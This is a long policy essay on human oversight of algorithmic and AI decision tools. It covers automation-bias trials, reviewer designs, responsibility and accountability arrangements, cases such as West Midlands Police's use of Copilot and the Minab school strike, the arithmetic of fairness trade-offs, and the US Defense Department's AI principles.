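Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and get little help from explanations. Green's more original argument is that requiring human oversight lets agencies adopt tools that nobody would accept if the tools decided alone. The oversight makes these tools look legitimate without improving them, and it shifts the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong.

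One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a proprietary risk score when sentencing. The court relied partly on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score and on written warnings about its limits. Neither safeguard protects the defendant much if judges can't tell which scores are wrong.

Letting reviewers overrule the tool can itself cause harm. After Kentucky gave judges risk scores for bail decisions, the judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). In the formula, these overrides raise *f*, and they raise it more for Black defendants.

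Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the tool.

The strongest argument for human review is that people catch failures nobody planned for, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found an example. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its child-welfare hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20. A fault in the live data feed set some inputs to zero, which made some scores wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the visits supported this choice, as the county opened a case or offered services after more than half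 of the visits to families whose score was too low and after 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The county marked the riskiest cases as mandatory to investigate, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 57% of the cases labelled by mistake, compared with 66% of all labelled cases. Some of the decisions to drop a case were surely right, because risk was only one reason to investigate, but the difference between the two rates is far smaller than 19 to 1.

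De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have only worked with a score may not be able to catch its errors. An agency could have them decide some cases without the score, to build and keep the skill.

Allegheny's workers show that oversight can work under good conditions, but Green is still right to ask each agency for evidence that its own oversight works. An agency that has only written "a human makes the final decision" into its policy has no such evidence, and should assess the tool as if no one reviewed its output.

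### Which designs help reviewers

| Design | What it might achieve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | An independent first judgement | Mixed |
| Explanations | Easier checking | Conflicting, depends on the format |
| Warnings on doubtful cases | Attention where it is needed | Gains in two small trials |
| Workload limits | Time to check | Mostly indirect |
| Planted test cases | An estimate of *c* | Sound as a measure, little tested as a remedy |
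| Override tracking | An estimate of *f* | Sound as a measure, little tested as a remedy |
| Second readers | More errors caught | One good field trial of teams, without a comparison with single readers |

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that people over-rely on a tool less when they are asked to decide before seeing its output. Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from deciding first, and clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right in that trial, so following it helped, and deciding first matters most when the tool is wrong. The order also affected the model's answers. When clinicians typed in their own diagnoses first, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of them in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A hospital that wants two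 separate opinions should therefore keep the clinician's answer from the model until both have finished.

Institutions also need to record the first judgement to use a standard measure of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure, which counts the cases in which a person was right and then changed to the tool's wrong answer.

Explanations had better results in a newer trial than they did in 2023. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors, but their figures give this limited support. When both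 the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. Part of the gain may have come from the model's accuracy, which was 80% when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not.

Radiologists did worst with the format that resembled ordinary medical practice, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the top suggestion was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain some of these differences. The research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, and can otherwise increase it. A claims summary that links each sentence to a page of the file would probably be easy enough to check, but a coloured patch on an X-ray might not be.

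Warnings about particular cases have shown more promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, and the light will be green whenever the other models share the mistake.

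A reminder of responsibility can work in a similar way if it comes at the right moment. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this on 96 physicians in four groups. Physicians who were told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of diagnoses right, about the same as the 59.2% in the control group. Those who saw a prompt about responsibility only when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% right. Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu warn that staff might start to ignore such prompts over time, as they do other alerts.

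The case for limiting workload rests mainly on common sense. Hindi's *Green* (2025), a university news item, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that the evidence on time pressure is ambiguous and may depend on the task. Still, reviewers cannot check sources they do not have time to open. If a proper check of a claim takes 12 minutes, a reviewer can check 35 claims in a seven-hour day. An agency that expects 200 leaves about two minutes for each.

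Planted test cases let an institution measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Staff slip files with known errors into the normal queue and remove them before anyone acts on the result. With 50 such files, a catch rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If one file in a hundred is planted, ten reviewers who each read 35 files a day would get through 50 planted files in about three weeks. The planted errors should be as rare and varied as practical, because reviewers who expect them often will be more alert than usual.

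Planted errors don't measure how often reviewers change correct outputs to wrong ones, so the institution also has to track overrides and check how they turned out. The override rate alone is nearly useless because it doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. The reviewers in the earlier example overturned 3.9% of outputs, and about half of those changes were improvements. If they had overturned the same share at random, the final error rate would have been 8.5%.

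The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on who can overturn the tool. Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. If either can overturn the tool alone, they catch 64% of the errors but spoil almost 4% of the correct outputs, and the final error rate rises to 5.6%. If both must agree, they catch only 16% of the errors but spoil almost no correct outputs, and the rate falls to 4.2%. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, particularly if they look at the same screen, so the actual effects would be smaller. The calculation also leaves out discussion between reviewers. Grimon and Mills think group discussion may have contributed to the results in child protection, where larger teams used the score more fairly, but every team in their trial discussed its cases, so they couldn't measure how much it helped.

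## Who answers for a decision made with an opaque tool

When a tool is wrong and its reviewers miss the error, somebody has to answer for the decision. Suppose a benefits agency stops a disabled tenant's payments because of a mistaken fraud score. The vendor trained the model but warned in the manual that a score is not proof. The purchasing officer bought the best product on offer. A committee approved it on the test results it received, a manager set the threshold and the daily quota of files, and an official clicked "suspend". Each of them can truthfully say that the payments would have continued if somebody else had acted differently. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980.

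The law often leaves the question open too. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that in surgery, the surgeon is still responsible for the decision, but might be negligent for following a flawed recommendation or for ignoring a good one. An injured patient might also have a claim against the developer, for a defective design or a failure to warn, or against the hospital, for careless implementation or oversight. These possible claims don't establish how a court would divide the blame among the surgeon, developer and hospital.

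### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make it harder to assign responsibility. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it would do. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on its data and may change in use, so neither can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control to deserve blame, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

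The argument is about blame for a particular output, but institutions make many choices before a tool produces one. Even if a hospital can't explain why its sepsis alarm missed one patient, somebody decided to use the alarm despite its known error rate. A ship's captain answers for a grounding even if another officer was on watch, because that responsibility comes with the role. An institution can likewise assign responsibility for an AI tool to a role before anything goes wrong, whether or not anyone can explain the model.

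Assigning roles in advance doesn't close every responsibility gap. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and the active duty to prevent harm. Assigning roles deals well with the last two, because it settles who must explain the decision to a public body and who must keep the tool safe. But it can't make anyone culpable if everyone acted reasonably. In that case, the institution should probably compensate the person it harmed without looking for someone to punish.

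### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it may take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water, but an indicator light showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent. Early accounts blamed the operators for misreading the situation.

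A nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis alert is in a similar position. The alert was one of seven, the other six were false, and the nurse had no say in the threshold that triggered them. After the patient dies, however, the alert in the record looks like a warning that any competent nurse would have acted on.

Naming someone as responsible can create a crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, if the institution picks someone too junior. Before assigning the role, the institution should check that the person can see the test results, has time to read them and can switch the tool off. People can also use the idea of a crumple zone as an excuse. An official who had an hour for each file and never opened one deserves some of the blame, however bad the software was.

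### Four ways to assign responsibility

| Arrangement | What it adds | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each use | One person whom anyone can question | The owner lacks the power to stop the tool, or leaves |
| A committee | Several kinds of expertise | No member answers for a joint decision |
| A senior executive with personal duties | A budget, authority and something to lose | The executive hears only what staff report |
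| Separate operator, reviewer and auditor | A check by someone who does not want the tool approved | The reviewer gives way to pressure, or everyone relies on the same evidence |

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that an identifiable person should answer for every consequential decision, "Not a committee, function, or title". They write mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, but extend the argument to organisations that use it, such as hospitals. They propose recording, before a decision takes effect, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. They would add the outcome later. They also argue that the challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision being approved.

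Under the proposal, any later inquiry would also judge the decision by what the owner knew at the time. Without that protection, owners may behave like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. A hospital executive could avoid all blame for a sepsis alarm by never buying one, even if patients would have done better with it. The proposal rests on precedents from other fields, such as the cord any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. Nobody has tested the proposal on AI tools in hospitals or agencies.

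A committee can still do useful work if it advises and one person decides. Its members bring knowledge that no single owner has, and an owner who rejects their advice has to explain why in writing. If the committee itself decides, the minutes should at least show who objected.

British banking has gone furthest in making executives personally responsible. Under the senior managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Since May 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, has also expected banks that use their own models to calculate their capital to put a senior manager in charge of model risk.

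In 2023 the authority used these powers to fine Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready. The supplier, a sister company of the bank, had built a new IT platform and was to run it. When TSB moved its customers to the platform in 2018, many of them couldn't get into their accounts. No AI was involved, but an executive who accepts a vendor's word that a sepsis alarm works takes much the same risk. A duty to take "reasonable steps" may also encourage executives to collect paperwork to prove they asked, even if they didn't understand the answer.

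Banks also separate the people who use a model from those who check it. Under the usual three lines of defence, the business unit runs the model, an independent risk team reviews it, and internal auditors check that both did their jobs. In 2011 guidance, US bank regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the skill to find a model's faults, no stake in its approval, and enough influence to get changes made. The guidance covered models that banks bought as well as those they built.

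JPMorgan Chase had separate model reviewers, but they did not prevent one of the best-known model failures. In January 2012 they approved a new way to measure the risk of a credit portfolio run from London, and the reported risk fell by about half. The bank's own inquiry later found that a formula divided by a sum instead of an average. It also found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure from the unit that wanted the model. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The reviewers were formally independent but apparently had too little influence to make the unit wait. A hospital's statistician could easily be in the same position when a chief executive has already announced a launch date.

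### Whether several accountable bodies are better than one

In the 2024 survey of US hospitals, Chang and colleagues found that 74% of those with predictive AI held more than one body accountable for evaluating it.

| Who is accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals that use it |
|---|---|
| A dedicated committee or task force | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| A clinical decision support committee | 56% |
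| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

The shares add up to nearly three accountable bodies per hospital. Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines of defence in banking, but the resemblance may be superficial. In a bank, each line has a different job, and the auditors check the reviewers. The survey question covered only who was accountable for evaluation, so a hospital with three bodies might have an operator, a reviewer and an auditor, or three groups that each assume another has read the vendor's report. It didn't cover who answers when the tool harms a patient, or who can turn the tool off.

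As a hypothetical example, if one body would find half of all faults, three that work independently and just as hard would find 87.5%. If each makes less effort because the others are also checking, and finds only a fifth, the three together would find about 49%, slightly fewer than the single body would. If all three read the same flawed test report, they will miss the same faults however hard they work.

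The 74% figure is therefore consistent with either good oversight or hardly any. A hospital can find out which it has by asking each body what fault it last found and who would suspend the sepsis alarm if it had to be suspended tonight. If the bodies named different people, or nobody, that would suggest that responsibility is diffuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and require the hospital either to have a way to stop the tool that somebody has used or tested, or to admit that nobody has done so.

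### What an institution can produce when the model is opaque

Even if nobody can explain why a model gave a claimant a score of 83, a court, an auditor or the claimant can still demand a good deal from the institution. An opaque model makes it harder to give reasons for a decision, but does not excuse the institution from saying which official or body made it.

The institution can keep records that let someone reconstruct the decision. Besides the monitoring log of inputs, scores and versions, these should include the approval, the test results the approver had seen, and the instructions staff were following that day. When staff use a chatbot, they need to save the question, the answer and any sources it cited, and mark which statements in their own report came from the chatbot. Otherwise, a colleague who reads the report later won't know which statements to doubt more than others.

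The institution can also give its own reasons. A claimant can dispute "your bank statements show rent from a second property" more easily than "the system rated you high-risk". An official who can't find a specific reason like the first in the file is relying on the score alone, and the agency should not stop a payment on that basis. Written reasons can be a pretext, and they are easier to think of after seeing a high score. A reviewer could test for this by asking a second official to decide a sample of cases without the score.

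A right of appeal is most useful when the person hearing it can look at the original evidence and overturn the result. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should check whether the same fault affected other people, because most of them will never complain. If 250 claimants wrongly lose money and one in ten of them appeals, a perfect appeals office will correct 25 cases and leave 225 people without their payments.

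Caputo proposes that when a software update changes outcomes so much that it amounts to amending the rule the agency applies, the agency should have to go through the legal process for amending a rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards. This deference would reward testing, but courts would need some way to tell a demanding audit from a formality. Caputo recognises how burdensome procedure can become, and describes a recent revision of an American air-quality standard that took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number.

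### Two court cases on explanation and vendor liability

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a person can demand to know about an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, partly on grounds of trade secrecy.

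The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they could understand. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A firm can often find that out, even with an opaque system, by changing one input at a time and running the model again. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in cases that involve trade secrets.

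The ruling interprets the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and so binds courts throughout the EU, but it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had extended that category to include a score on which a lender "draws strongly". An agency whose officials genuinely weigh other evidence may therefore fall outside the ruling, and its claimants would then have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons.

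*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, is about whether a vendor can share liability with its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time, once in the middle of the night and within an hour of applying. He sued Workday for discrimination, but not the employers. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their candidate screening to it. The judge contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet or an email program, whose maker takes no part in the decision.

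In May 2025 the judge also gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday denies discriminating. Both rulings were about how the case could proceed, and neither established that the software treats anyone unfairly or that vendors are liable in general. The rulings also offer employers little protection, since an agent's liability normally adds to that of the organisation it acts for. They do give vendors a reason to test for bias, which few contracts do, and to keep the results.

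### West Midlands Police and Microsoft Copilot

In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, a body convened by the city council, considered whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had at first planned for them to attend. The force changed its mind after a video call with Dutch police about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, and after reading Dutch reports on the disorder. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who took notes threw them away after writing them up in an email.

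The British MPs' report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) and the chief inspector of constabulary's letter in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) give a fairly exact timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally, without material inaccuracies in the commander's own account |
| 10 October | A commander's letter to the group's chair includes inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
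| 16 October | The group advises that Maccabi supporters should get no tickets |
| 24 October | A written police report repeats the errors and adds more, including a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place |
| 1 December | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping" |
| 6 January | Guildford tells them that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
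| 12 January | Guildford writes to correct this: the source was Microsoft Copilot |

The force later apologised and suspended Copilot, according to OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). That summary, which was written by AI, attributes the ban to Copilot's false information. This is too simple, because the group had decided eight days before the invented match appeared in writing. But some AI-sourced claims had reached the chair on 10 October, and the group used the 24 October report to reconsider the question from the beginning. Copilot may have helped to keep the ban in place, but the police favoured the ban before the invented match appeared.

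People also made many errors without Copilot. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200. The report also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment. The force already had a separate intelligence unit to check such material, but part of the report bypassed it.

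When people asked who was responsible for the ban, it became clear that several bodies had shaped it. The elected police and crime commissioner wrote that "accountability and liability" lay with the safety advisory group and that the ban was not a police decision. The MPs agreed that formal responsibility ultimately rested with the council, but found that the police had driven the decision. They criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. They also thought the commissioner had put defending the chief constable above holding him to account.

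Naming an owner for Copilot would not have solved this on its own, because staff were using it without authorisation and the force had no official use for anyone to own. A rule that someone must open the source of every factual claim before the report goes out would have caught the invented match, whether a person or a tool had supplied it. Executives also depend heavily on being told what their staff know. The chief constable's colleagues knew about Copilot by 6 January and did not brief him. But MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, and the Home Affairs Committee said his failure to check showed a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

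Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reports that Guildford stepped down in January 2026 and received £57,800. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. Still, it extends beyond the person who typed the query, who Elish's account suggests might have been left to answer for it alone. Getting this far took a newspaper investigation, two hearings in Parliament and an inspectorate that could demand some 200 documents.

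### The school in Minab

Much less is public about the most serious case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead. In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

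US forces were using Palantir's Maven targeting system. Newsweek reported in November that it had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The link between Maven and this school is much less certain.

| Question | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Maven recommend the school as a target? | Bloomberg reported that it did. The Pentagon has published no finding |
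| Did a person approve the strike? | Retired general David Petraeus believes so. No official record is public |
| Did Anthropic's Claude play a part? | Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Nobody has established what it did, if anything |
| Was the software at fault? | Officials reportedly cited overreliance on AI among several causes. Palantir rejects blame for its software |

The accounts of what went wrong come mostly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's unpublished review. They described outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises these accounts, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause.

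Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. This could be true even if the officials are right. If the military's data still described the building as a legitimate target, software that put it on a list would have worked as designed, and the fault would lie with whoever should have updated the data or checked the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. A supplier that doesn't know how its customer used a model can't explain the decision, so the customer has the duty to explain it.

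A human signature also does little to settle who is responsible. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once, and planners may have approved some targets long before the war, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. An inquiry would need to establish that, along with how old the images were, what the screen displayed, and whether anybody had raised a doubt. If an officer had two minutes and an outdated photograph, blaming that officer alone would make them a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

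The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections, although the report had been almost finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an openly hostile account, describes this as deliberate suppression. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released the findings, according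 to Newsweek.

Some of the investigators' findings may already have changed practice. The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. That might help if the AI compares old records with fresh images, but if it relies on the same outdated material as the analysts did, it will probably confirm their mistake. Outsiders can't tell which method Central Command uses while the report is not public.

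## Turning ethical principles into requirements and checks

Many institutions that use AI for serious decisions have published ethical principles, and fairness is usually one of them. But nobody can test a tool against the word "fair". Before the principle can block a purchase or switch off a tool, somebody has to turn it into a requirement, choose a measure, set a limit, collect evidence and decide what happens if the tool goes over the limit. For a benefits agency that wants to use a fraud score, the chain might look like this:

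| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle | The agency treats claimants fairly |
| Requirement | Honest claimants in one group should not face many more wrongful investigations than those in another |
| Measure | The share of honest claimants in each group whom the tool flags |
| Threshold | A difference of at most 5 percentage points |
| Evidence | Investigations of a random sample of claims from each group, flagged or not, during a silent trial |
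| Decision | The head of benefits approves, restricts or rejects the tool and publishes the reasons |

An agency that has a measure but no threshold can report a gap of 17 points every quarter and never have to act on it. Most of the ethical disagreement is about the requirement, because people can reasonably derive different requirements from the same principle. One official might want flags to be right equally often in both groups, while another might want people who commit fraud to be equally likely to be caught in either group. Both sound as fair as the requirement in the table, but an agency usually can't meet all three.

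### Why a tool can't be fair in every sense

The conflict comes from arithmetic. For any group of people:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-cases that the tool flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who are true cases. PPV is the positive predictive value, and TPR is the true-positive rate, another name for sensitivity.

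The formula can be derived by counting flags in a group of *N* people. The group contains *pN* true cases, and the tool flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false flags is TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* non-cases gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose a fraud score has a positive predictive value (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) and a true-positive rate (the share of fraudulent claims that are flagged) of 60% in two groups of 1,000 claimants. In group A, 20% of claims are fraudulent. The score flags 120 of the 200 fraudulent claimants and 80 of the 800 honest ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. In group B, 40% of claims are fraudulent. The score flags 240 of the 400 fraudulent claimants and 160 of the 600 honest ones, a false-positive rate of 26.7%. An honest person in group B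 is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A, even though the positive predictive value and true-positive rate are the same in both groups.

The agency could aim for a different kind of equality, but some other measure would then differ:

| Equal in both groups | Unequal | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| PPV 60%, TPR 60% | FPR: 10% in A, 26.7% in B | Honest claimants in B |
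| TPR 60%, FPR 10% | PPV: 60% in A, 80% in B | People flagged in A, whose flags are wrong twice as often |
| PPV 60%, FPR 10% | TPR: 60% in A, 22.5% in B | Taxpayers, because most fraud in B goes undetected |

A given product may not be able to achieve the rates in every row, since moving a threshold changes several rates at once. A more accurate tool would reduce the harm. With a positive predictive value of 90% and the same true-positive rate, the false-positive rates would be 1.7% and 4.4%. Far fewer honest people would be investigated, although the ratio between the two groups' false-positive rates would stay the same. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool flags no one falsely.

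The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, during an argument about COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups. Both statements could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

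Recorded base rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. In the earlier example, two districts had equal fraud, but one seemed to have five times as much because investigators had checked more of its claims. An agency should therefore investigate random samples to find out whether the base rates really differ before accepting any inequality as unavoidable.

If they do differ, the best row depends on what a flag does to people, so statistics can't determine it. There is a strong case for equalising false-positive rates when a flag can cost someone their income. If the flag brings help, as a sepsis alarm does, a hospital may care more about missing the same share of sick patients in each group. The official who answers for the decisions should make this choice, after a statistician has set out the options and people from the affected groups have had a say. If nobody chooses, the vendor's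 default threshold will determine who bears the errors. Rebocho and colleagues found 23 documents on fairness measures among the 66 they reviewed, but concluded that developers and vendors still lack guidance on managing the trade-offs.

### Correcting unfair results without access to the model

A buyer that finds an unacceptable gap usually can't retrain the model, so it has to adjust the output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of doing this on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges use AI models to predict at enrolment which students are unlikely to finish their programme, so that advisers can contact them early.

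The researchers couldn't experiment on the college's commercial system, so they trained a similar model on the same data. The corrections could use this model's scores, the students' demographic groups and past outcomes, and one also used other student data, but none could inspect or retrain the model. The researchers measured the results on 42,138 records kept out of training.

Two of the corrections widened the gap they were supposed to close:

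| | International students predicted to succeed | Domestic students predicted to succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 91.6% | 75.6% | 16.0 points |
| Changing borderline predictions | 92.1% | 71.3% | 20.8 points |
| Changing predictions that seem biased | 95.6% | 75.6% | 20.0 points |

The researchers had programmed both corrections to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. There were fewer international students than domestic ones, so the corrections favoured international students, whom the model already rated more highly. When the researchers reran the borderline method and set it to favour the group with the lower predicted success, the gap shrank to 8.6 points. The other method then changed nothing, because it was designed to correct for a minority.

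"Favoured" can be misleading here, because a student predicted to succeed gets no call from an adviser. Under the second correction, the model wrongly predicted success for 77.3% of unsuccessful international students, up from 56.3%. These students looked better off on the fairness measure but were less likely to get help.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the figures on a dashboard while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse. In their clearest example, a method nearly closed the gap between women and men in how many successful students the model recognised. It predicted success for almost everyone, so the share of struggling women the model missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7%. Another method made the predicted success rates of all groups roughly equal by flagging about half of all students. At that rate, each adviser at a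 college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

The study is a simulation at a single college, and the researchers could not check whether their model's predictions resembled the commercial system's. No adviser or student responded to the changed flags. The college also counts students who transfer elsewhere as unsuccessful, so some "errors" may not be meaningful ones. The misdirected corrections came from the researchers' own adaptations, and another programmer might have defined disadvantage differently. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't guide anyone else's decisions. But a buyer could easily install a correction with the same hidden assumption, and would not notice if its dashboard showed only one measure.

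A buyer can check for this with little effort. It should ask which group the correction treats as disadvantaged and why, then compare both kinds of error in each group before and after the correction. It should also count how many people the corrected tool would flag, because even a fair list is no use if it is too long for staff to work through. McConvey and colleagues suggest giving student boards authority over the fairness criteria, which would at least make the choice visible.

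### The US Defense Department's principles

The US Defense Department has spent more than six years trying to put its AI principles into practice. It adopted five in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

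In May 2021 the deputy secretary set six tenets for putting the principles into effect. They cover governance, the trust of the people who use the systems in combat, how the department develops and buys products, the validation of requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices across the department. The offices appointed leads, and in 2023 the department released a toolkit that guides project teams through an ethical assessment.

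The department had finished a little over half of these tasks by April 2026, but a finished task may be a document or an appointment. GAO's survey of ten parts of the department gives a better idea of what reached individual systems. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Yet four respondents said that no requirement for their chosen system matched the department's tenets, EconoTimes reported. Those systems therefore had no requirements that could be used to check whether they followed the tenets.

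Buying from vendors made some principles harder to apply. Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The "traceable" principle is hard to turn into a requirement if the contract doesn't give the department that information.

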